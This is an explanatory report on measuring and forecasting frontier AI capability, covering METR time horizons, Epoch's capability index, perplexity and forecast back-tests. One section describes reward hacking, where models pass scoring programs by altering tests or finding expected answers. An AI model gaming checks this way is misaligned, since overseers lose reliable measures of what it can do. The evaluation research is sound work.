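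The results on judgment tasks can't yet serve as a second trend line, because a rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress but doesn't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the post, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Is a tenfold gain always the same size?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length reduces a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. If so, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks should require as much new ability as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models.

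They compared four ways of predicting whether a model will complete a task. To test each one on new results, they divided the tasks' 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups, and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted the results in every group. They measured error partly with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. If a method predicts an 80% chance of success, its error is 0.04 when the model succeeds and 0.64 when it fails.

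| Method | How task length affects success | Results on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original | A straight line with a separate slope for each AI model | Worse than the shared slope on 11 of 12 measures |
| Shared slope | A straight line with the same slope for all | The baseline for the other two |
| Shared curve | A curve that can be steep at some lengths and flat at others | Better than the baseline on all 12 |
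| Shared curve with task difficulty | The same, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty | Better than the baseline on all 12 |

The last method uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

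A small gain in ability can thus raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires a much larger gain. As a hypothetical example, if difficulty were 10 for 3-minute tasks, 11 for 30-minute tasks and 16 for 5-hour tasks, and ability rose by two points a year, the first tenfold increase would take six months and the second two and a half years. A developer that extrapolated from the first increase would expect the 5-hour horizon two years too early.

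The correction matters mainly for older models. Most of the improvement in prediction came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly identical curves.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's chart may be tracking general ability on its task suite, which is slightly different from the time horizon on its label. Their item response model gives each AI model an ability score that isn't in units of time. When they rescaled these scores to fit on METR's chart, the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's straight-line method averages over the flat stretch, so its points follow general ability even where they misstate the length of task a model can handle.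 The steady upward trend therefore still holds, but the number of minutes at a given point may be wrong.

Nobody knows whether the relationship between difficulty and human time stays straight for tasks longer than a day, the range METR entered in November. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could move the horizon from a week to a month and set off a false alarm. If difficulty rises sharply after a week, the horizon might barely move while models kept improving. A straight-line fit wouldn't reveal either problem. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so readers can see any flat or steep stretches.

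### How good are the human timings?

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR bases its results on an extremely small and biased sample of people. With about four attempts per task, one unusually fast or slow engineer can substantially change a task's estimated length, but METR's formula treats each length as exact.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters by allowing for the small number of attempts, the people who failed, and the tasks whose lengths were only estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analysis is a blog post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code,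 but the code is public.

An error that changes every task's time by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. The absolute level does matter to a developer whose danger threshold is a month of actual human work. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 would shift the date of crossing that threshold by more than four months.

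METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, which makes models look weaker than they are. A task that defeats some engineers probably takes the average engineer longer than the successful times suggest, and counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. On the other hand, METR times generally skilled programmers rather than specialists, which makes models look stronger. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites estimates that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast.

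ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, which would affect the doubling time. For example, if the engineers who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the 4-minute tasks, the 16-hour tasks would have taken the slower group 32 hours. Going from 4 minutes to 32 hours takes 8.9 doublings instead of 7.9, so the doubling time would be 11% shorter. METR could settle the question by releasing data on who attempted which tasks.

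### Is a 50% success rate too low?

After the Mythos Preview result in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that a 50% success rate was a low and arbitrary bar, since an employee who failed at half of their tasks would not keep the job for long. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he also argued that METR's tasks had not really run out, because there was still plenty of room for improvement at success rates of 80% or 95%.

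METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which has grown in much the same way as the 50% horizon but is far shorter. For Mythos Preview, it was about 4 hours. Marcus is right that METR could keep measuring the 80% horizon for longer with the same tasks, because the 80% point falls among shorter tasks, and the suite has more of those.

Higher success thresholds soon become impractical. In the example with a 320-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a 95% horizon of 11 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than 2 minutes. A few faulty tasks could also make these figures meaningless. If 2% of the tasks at every length reject correct answers, as many coding tasks have turned out to do, no model can reach 99% at any length.

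The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A company that lets a model work unsupervised needs a high rate, but a low one may be enough for a criminal who can try again and loses nothing by failing. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success.

But at its 50% horizon, a model could complete half of the tasks every time and the other half never, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's data are closer to this pattern than the formula implies. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, whereas the shared-slope method would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker with one particular target less than the 97% suggests, though an attacker who can choose among many targets needs only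 one that the model can handle.

### How far do the results extend beyond the suite?

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, so the instructions have to be more precise than office instructions often are. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Lee adds that workers often have to figure out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

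METR responded by adding the open-ended tasks of November 2026, and the weaker results on them support the critics, as does other recent evidence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its employees. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that take people two to four hours (*Research acceleration*, OpenAI, 2026). METR's chart would lead one to expect a much higher rate for tasks of that length.

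The trend is still useful for forecasting if the gap between the suite and real work stays constant. For example, if horizons on real work were always a tenth as long, they would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, or about a year later at the current rate, and the developer could add a year to its forecast. But Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that the gap is growing.

Marcus also objects that the horizon covers only software. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can do most things that people do in 16 hours. METR found that the method doesn't always work in other fields. For questions about videos, the time people needed poorly predicted whether models would succeed, and METR doubted that a time horizon made sense there. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak relationship between the time people needed and model success across a wide range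 of paid work. A software horizon is poor evidence about a danger such as biological weapons, which depends on laboratory skill. It is more relevant to AI research and to cyberattacks, for which other testers have measured separate horizons.

### What counts as success when a model cheats?

A model may pass a task's scoring program without doing what the task asks, for example by altering the test or finding the expected answer in a file. Researchers call this reward hacking. When METR built Time Horizon 1.1, it removed or revised tasks that made reward hacking easy, but testers still have to decide how to score the remaining cases.

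Whether cheating counts as success can change the horizon substantially. Suppose a model completes 40% of four-hour tasks properly and passes another 10% by cheating. Its 50% horizon is four hours if the cheating counts as success, but two and a half hours if it counts as failure and the slope is 0.6. The lower figure could be too low, since the model might have completed some of those tasks properly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

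Reporting both figures would give a better early warning than choosing one, because together they give a range for the model's ability. The rate of cheating is also worth reporting separately, because a model that cheats more often than its predecessor is harder to trust with unsupervised work, even if its horizon hasn't changed.

### Does any horizon mark a danger?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not express the thresholds described earlier as time horizons. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, did use task lengths, but to predict how fast AI would improve, not to set limits beyond which a model would be too dangerous. According to Naam, it projected that models would complete tasks several months long by about now and tasks more than a year long by the end of 2027.

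A length of time is hard to turn into such a limit because it measures effort rather than harm. A week spent building an accounting program counts the same as a week spent finding a way into a power company's network. To justify a limit in hours, a developer would have to start from a threat model, list the tasks an AI would have to complete to cause the harm, and time skilled people on those tasks.

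The developer would also have to choose a success rate. For example, a company might worry about models taking over its research engineers' projects, which usually last two weeks, or 80 working hours. It could treat a 50% horizon of 80 hours as dangerous, or wait for an 80% horizon of 80 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon reaches 80 hours only when the 50% horizon is about 400 hours, which at the current rate is eight months later.

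People could agree on a threshold and still dispute the measurement. The developer with an alarm at 17 hours might, as a precaution, act when the upper end of a model's confidence interval passes that level. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end was 21 hours on the original suite and 12 hours on Time Horizon 1.1, so only the original suite would have set off the alarm. The developer would therefore need to settle on the suite and the statistical method, along with the threshold, before seeing the results.

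It would also need to run the tests itself. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements may appear some time after a model's release and that it may skip some models.

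## Can many benchmarks be joined into one measure of progress?

METR's chart relies on one suite of tasks, so it stops being informative when models outgrow that suite. Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT and GPT-2, OpenAI's first two language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other extreme, the reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both answer nearly every question correctly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

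A long-run trend therefore needs several benchmarks joined end to end. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, developed a way to do this. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

### Comparing models that took different tests

The method borrows from item response theory, which testing specialists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Suppose Ana gets 80% on one exam and Ben gets 60% on another. Nobody can tell who is better without knowing which exam is harder. But suppose Carla takes both, and gets 90% on Ana's exam and 50% on Ben's. She did better than Ana and worse than Ben, so Ben is probably the best of the three, despite scoring lower than Ana.

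Item response theory turns this reasoning into a formula. In the version that Ho and colleagues use, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. The log-odds of the expected score are α × (*C* − *D*), so the formula resembles METR's curve with benchmark difficulty in place of task length.

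Testing specialists usually apply the theory to right and wrong answers on individual questions. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one question and use its average score, because results on individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks. One drawback is that a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice.

### An example with three models and two benchmarks

Suppose Models A, B and C were released in that order. A was tested only on an old benchmark, because the newer one didn't exist yet. B and C were tested on both.

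| | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | 98% | 73% | 4 |

Giving the old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 sets the scale. A model's capability then equals the log-odds of its score on that benchmark, which are 0 for A, 2 for B and about 4 for C. On the new benchmark, B and C have log-odds of −1 and 1. This gap of two units matches the gap between their capabilities, so the new benchmark also has a slope of 1. Its difficulty is 3, halfway between the capabilities of B and C. The formula predicts that A, which wasn't tested on the new benchmark, would have scored about 5% on it.

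On the old benchmark alone, progress seems to have slowed, because B scored 38 percentage points higher than A, while C scored only 10 points higher than B. The two gains are equal on the common scale.

But the old benchmark is saturated for Model C, so C's estimated capability depends heavily on its exact score. The estimate would be 3.5 if C had scored 97% and 4.6 if it had scored 99%, and a few faulty questions could easily shift the score by that much. C would still rank above B, but its lead could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.6 units. If C had never taken the old benchmark, its lead would be impossible to determine, because a small lead on a steep benchmark produces the same scores as a large lead on a shallow one.

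### How Epoch AI builds the index

The result depends less on any one score when the models have more benchmarks in common. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

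The scores alone can't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to fix two values, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

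The public index instead fixes the scores of two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version calculates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes their average with a 90% interval. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, the range where benchmarks are most informative. The two fixed models have no interval, so every other model's interval describes its uncertainty relative to them.

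The same gain on the index can look very different on two benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model improves from 140 to 150 points on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so someone who watched only ARC-AGI might report a sudden leap.

A score of 150 has no meaning by itself. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI advises readers to use the index only for comparisons and says it may later change the two fixed points. A developer that set an alarm at 160 points would therefore have to specify the version of the index. For scale, *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers, compared four pairs of models, each pair from the same family and about one major generation apart, and found an average difference of 12 points.

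### Has progress been faster since 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The two models that anchor the public index are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the index, so 0.55 units equals about 13 points.

A single straight line hides an increase in the rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues let the slope change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, when the rate rose from the equivalent of about 8 points a year to about 16. The time the best models took to gain 12 points, the typical gap between two generations, fell from nearly a year and a half to nine months.

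METR's time horizons also suggest faster growth from 2024. Ho and colleagues compare the drop in METR's doubling time from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speedup, with the 1.95-fold speedup on their own scale. The two results support each other but aren't fully independent, because both cover many of the same models.

Ho and colleagues tested the reliability of their method on simulated data. When growth doubled and the data were moderately noisy, the method detected the change within two to three months. But when growth was constant, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The method counted a change as an acceleration only if growth at least doubled, and the change in the real data fell just short of that. The evidence for faster progress is therefore good but not conclusive.

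Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the acceleration, since every model that set a new record on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the acceleration is estimated to have begun several months before the first of them. The estimated date may be imprecise, or something else may have sped up progress first.

The trend also depends on the benchmarks that connect old models to new ones. On six of the ten linking benchmarks in Zhu's price study, models of about the same estimated capability scored differently depending on the year they were released, a possible sign of contamination. Developers themselves had reported 40% of the scores on the linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others.

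When Zhu removed those six, the average gain over 18 months changed little, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. This suggests that a few contaminated benchmarks needn't distort the overall trend much. But the distances between models did change, which shifted his price estimates. A warning system has to estimate how far a model is from a limit, so those distances need to be right.

### Is capability one quantity?

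Ho and colleagues built the index on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. They acknowledge that this is false and chose the assumption for its simplicity. It works fairly well in practice, as their formula explained on average 81% of the variation in models' results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

The errors follow a pattern. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its overall capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that most of the variation came from two dimensions. The first was general capability. The second combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and he named it "Claudiness"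 because that profile is common among Claude models.

Zhu's study of twelve benchmarks also found a dominant general ability. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and the strongest common factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three or eight abilities, but notes that the number depends as much on the rule for counting them as on the data.

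Benchmark scores may be correlated partly because developers improve even unrelated abilities every year. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the strongest factor. When he removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, that factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 model configurations, however, the uncertainty was so large that the true effect could be zero.

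Release dates can't replace the index, though. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet came out on the same day, but Opus was clearly more capable. *Frontier Lag* therefore uses the index, which it calls the "least-bad option", but draws no main conclusion from a difference in index scores unless release dates point in the same direction. It also repeats its main estimates with two other scales, one based on people's votes between chatbots.

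A single score predicts some benchmarks better than others. In Zhu's study, the average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on a held-out benchmark of professional work, and three separate factors explained 81%. That would be good enough to choose models for closer study, but with about a fifth of the variation unexplained, a model could still be unusually good at one dangerous skill without its average showing it.

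### Does a general index predict dangerous skills?

Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover areas such as professional work, academic knowledge and following instructions, not attacks on networks or help with weapons. Scores on the twelve rise together, but that doesn't prove that dangerous skills rise with them.

The best evidence from outside the index concerns software. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons for about 60% of the models with both, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate (R² = 0.85) than those from most single benchmarks (median R² = 0.62). At the time, a gain of about 5 index points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. General capability may therefore be a useful guide to cyberattacks that need long stretches of programming, but it is much less informative about whether a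 model could coach a novice through laboratory work.

A general scale can be a poor measure of a narrow skill such as chess. Zhu took five benchmarks with published answers to individual questions, estimated the models' ability on each, and compared the resulting rankings with his general scale. The median correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10. If a dangerous skill were as weakly correlated with the general scale, the scale would hardly help to identify the models that have it.

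Epoch AI warns, in a passage that *Frontier Lag* quotes, that models built for a narrow field can score low on the index "despite being very capable within their domain". For example, a model trained mainly to design proteins might matter for biological weapons but score low on the index, or have too few results to appear at all. A developer that skipped the full assessment of every model with a low index score could miss such a model.

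The index is also least informative about tests that every model fails. Ho and colleagues think their method makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, because nearly all the scores are close to zero. Suppose the best model scores 1% on a test of a dangerous skill. We can't work out the test's slope from that score alone. The model is 57 index points away from scoring 50% if the test has the same slope as WeirdML, but only 22 points away if it has the same slope as ARC-AGI. At 16 points a year, reaching 50% would take three and a half years in the first case and less than a year and a half in the second.

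Once models start to pass some of the tasks, a developer can use the index to notice a model that is unexpectedly dangerous. For example, suppose a cyber benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an index score of 150 should get about 27% on it. If it instead gets 45%, it performs like a typical model with a score of 158, which puts it about six months ahead of the general trend in cyber. The developer would then have good reason to test it more thoroughly.

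Ho and colleagues suggest that users could also apply the method to a chosen set of benchmarks. A cyber index would combine easy hacking puzzles with harder attacks on simulated networks, and would keep working after the puzzles became saturated. To build one, researchers would need results from many models on overlapping tests. These are difficult to get when companies use private tests of dangerous capabilities and don't run one another's.

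### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to base shared limits on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer can get it from a single test as soon as pretraining ends, without combining benchmarks. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for.

Pachocki expects the measure to remain informative for longer than benchmarks. The benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most modern benchmarks would have been pointless for GPT-2. Predicting text involves both easy and difficult predictions. Almost any model can guess the bracket that closes a line of code, but predicting the next line may require understanding what the whole program is for. A model also gets credit for raising the probability of the right answer from 10%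 to 20%, whereas many benchmarks would mark it wrong both times.

The measure has a minimum above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. That minimum is unknown, so the size of an improvement is hard to judge. Suppose developers reduce log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70. If the minimum is 0.50, they have removed about a quarter of the removable error. If it is 0.65, they have removed more than half. Pachocki expects that near the minimum, smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so the chart could flatten just as models were improving most.

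The results also depend on the choice of text. OpenAI's published values measure how well its models predict the company's internal code. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, code is a poor test of their general ability. The values might also be a poor guide to a model's knowledge of biology. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that it used little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may result from how OpenAI measured it.

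Companies split text into tokens differently, but testers can correct for this by measuring the penalty per byte instead of per token. If one company's model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens with an average penalty of 0.80, and another's splits it into 200 tokens with an average penalty of 1.00, both have a total penalty of 200. They predict the text equally well, although the first model's lower average makes it look much better. Dividing the total by 1,000 bytes and converting to bits gives 0.29 bits per byte for both.

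Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure for comparisons between companies. Microsoft didn't need the measure because it uses the same system of tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies would need a shared set of texts that none of them had used in training. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that even then, a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

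OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o may also affect the company's own trend, and thezvi reports a concern that the published values don't correct for it. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the values would hide some of the progress after GPT-4.

A more serious gap is that log-perplexity misses the gains from reasoning at run time. Such reasoning lets a model solve much harder problems but doesn't lower its log-perplexity, which measures only how well the model predicts existing text. GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, equivalent to about 25 index points or two typical generations. Yet GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is even later than GPT-5, would have counted as almost the same model under a limit based only on log-perplexity.

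Pachocki acknowledges this gap and wants the limits to use other measurements as well. Thezvi accepts his account of the breakthroughs in mathematics but doubts it shows that lower log-perplexity caused them, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

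## Can the date of a crossing be forecast?

Once a developer has chosen a danger level and a way to measure progress, it can try to predict when its models will reach that level. It can extend the recent trend, estimate performance from the computing power it plans to use, infer a score from other benchmarks, or ask experienced forecasters. On past data, the best statistical methods were typically off by 8 to 10 percentage points of benchmark score. Forecasts of particular dangerous abilities have been much less accurate. Some gave dates that were years too late, and others overestimated how soon models would improve.

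### Extending the trend

The simplest method is to draw a line through the best models' scores so far and extend it. Ho and colleagues did this with the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At the past rate of 0.55 units a year, the best models would gain 1.65 units between October 2025 and October 2028. That is about 39 index points, or nearly twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

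This forecast assumes that progress will continue at the same pace. Ho and colleagues point out that growth in computing power might slow, or that AI might start to speed up AI research. Even if the pace stays constant, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, so the same gain could arrive any time from spring 2028 to summer 2029.

### Predicting from training compute

A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, so a forecast based on compute can come earlier than any test. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship as:

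C = k × ln(F) + b

*C* is the model's capability, *F* is the training compute, and *k* is how strongly capability responds to compute. Better training methods raise *b*. The forecast assumes that *k* will stay the same for larger models and that *b* will keep rising at its past rate.

Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. The estimates differ a good deal, but this matters only if compute stops growing:

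| | *k* from Llama 2 | *k* from Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of *k* | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Yearly gain from better methods | 0.26 units | 0.40 units |
| Yearly gain if compute quadruples every year | 13 index points | 13 index points |
| Yearly gain if compute stays the same | 6 index points | 10 index points |

Both estimates give almost the same forecast as long as compute quadruples every year. They differ on how much progress would continue without more compute, so a developer can't use them to predict how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay a dangerous ability.

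Outsiders can rarely use this method, because most leading companies no longer publish their training compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones in AI capability but became an audit of the evidence. It found few systems with records of both compute and capability. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses while it reasons about a problem.

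Owen found in 2024 that compute could predict average performance across a large set of tasks but not performance on individual tasks. This is a serious limitation for a developer worried about one dangerous skill.

### Predicting from other benchmarks

*Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) proposed predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its results on several others. It used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This average explained about 80% of the variation. The method assumes that the relationship between general ability and the target benchmark score will be the same for new models as it was for older ones.

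On its own, the method can't give a date, because it needs test results from a model that already exists. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, solved this by forecasting in two steps:

Ability = a + b × date

Log-odds of score = c + d × ability

The first line extends the trend in general ability, and the second converts that ability into a score. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hacking test, general ability rises by 10 points a year, and each point adds 0.2 to the log-odds. The forecast is 65% after one year and 93% after two. The score a year before the 20% result would have been about 3%, so a straight line through those two scores would predict only 37% after one year.

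Pimpale and colleagues tried measuring ability with a combined benchmark score and with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings are available for nearly all leading models and have no maximum. But they only measure a model relative to the others on the site, and people's votes may be a poor measure of a skill such as hacking.

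### Do abilities appear suddenly?

These methods all assume that abilities improve smoothly. In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues noticed that performance on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, jumped. Wei and colleagues examined such jumps the same year in *Emergent abilities of large language models*. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, the scores of earlier models would give no warning.

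Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023). As Pimpale and colleagues summarise it, they showed that a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another. All-or-nothing scoring can produce this effect, as in the earlier example of a ten-step attack. Here the chance of success at each step rises by five points from one model to the next:

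| | Success at each step | Success on the whole task | Straight-line forecast for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 11% | |
| Second model | 85% | 20% | |
| Third model | 90% | 35% | 29% |
| Fourth model | 95% | 60% | 38% |

Extending the line from the first two whole-task scores gives a forecast of 38% for the fourth model, but extending the step scores and then multiplying gives the correct 60%.

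This shows that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden rise in the underlying skill, but it doesn't show that every jump comes from the scoring. On Ho and colleagues' scale, which gives credit for partial success across many benchmarks, the best models' capabilities began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Reasoning models also brought a sharp gain in mathematics in early 2025. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even on a smooth measure.

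The jump can still be dangerous even when another measure rises smoothly. An attacker who needs all ten steps succeeds in about one attempt in nine with the first model and six in ten with the fourth. Step scores can warn of this change, but nobody has shown that developers can reliably choose the right steps for an ability no model has yet.

### How the methods did on past data

A back-test shows how well a forecasting method would have done in the past. Researchers hide the later results, forecast them from the earlier ones, and compare the forecast with what happened. Pimpale and colleagues did this for 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group's results from those of all the earlier groups, starting with the second.

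They measured the error for the best models at each point by squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root:

| Forecast from | No intermediate step | Through Elo ratings | Through a combined benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

Forecasts based on release date improved when they used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step. Release date may work well because it reflects both growing compute and better training methods. But few leading models were available to test, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. Some of the periods covered only two months, so a developer that needs a year to prepare can't assume the error would stay this small.

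In a longer back-test, Ho and colleagues extended the trend in general capability from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. They chose this date because it was about the worst possible for a forecast, just before the first reasoning models. A forecast based only on the slower rate from before April 2024 would have fallen behind by about 8 index points a year, which is half a year of progress at the new pace.

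### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts published in advance are a stronger test than back-tests, because nobody can adjust the method after seeing the answer. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks that require models to act over many steps. The website AI Digest also collected predictions from 421 people of results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results.

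| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Median forecaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | No forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | No forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach it around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it a year before December 2026, though on only five of the seven tasks. The result fell within the interval, but a range of almost eight years is little use for planning.

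The statistical forecast and the human forecasts were both too high for software repairs and too low for hacking. Epoch AI suggests that many forecasters didn't extend the Cybench trend, and that some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. A forecast can therefore depend as much on companies' willingness to report a result as on a model's ability.

The software forecasts may have failed because the benchmark contained faulty tasks. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most about 84%, and both forecasts were higher than that. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, but it cited error rates of only 5–10%. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but 42% of that benchmark's problems also had errors, so the score was misleading.

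Elicitation can change a forecast by years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues tested it with simple tools, while the best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. Forecasts based on the best public results reach 90% in March 2026, while those based only on the simple tools reach it in January 2028. A developer worried about a skilled attacker would have to use the earlier date.

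### Asking people when a threshold will fall

Human forecasters can consider facts that a trend leaves out, such as a company's plans or a new training method. Relying on their forecasts assumes that they understand how the ability will develop, or that their good judgement on past questions carries over to this one. Researchers often compare subject experts with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on many topics.

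AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for biological and similar weapons would rise from medium to high. OpenAI raised both. A 30% chance doesn't make the weapons increase a great surprise, but many forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, although OpenAI's definition also covered helping people with basic training to create a threat.

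Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, the group predicted that three leading AI companies would have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One participant, who writes on Planned Obsolescence, somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Forecasting benchmark progress is a separate task from forecasting adoption, and the errors can run in opposite directions.

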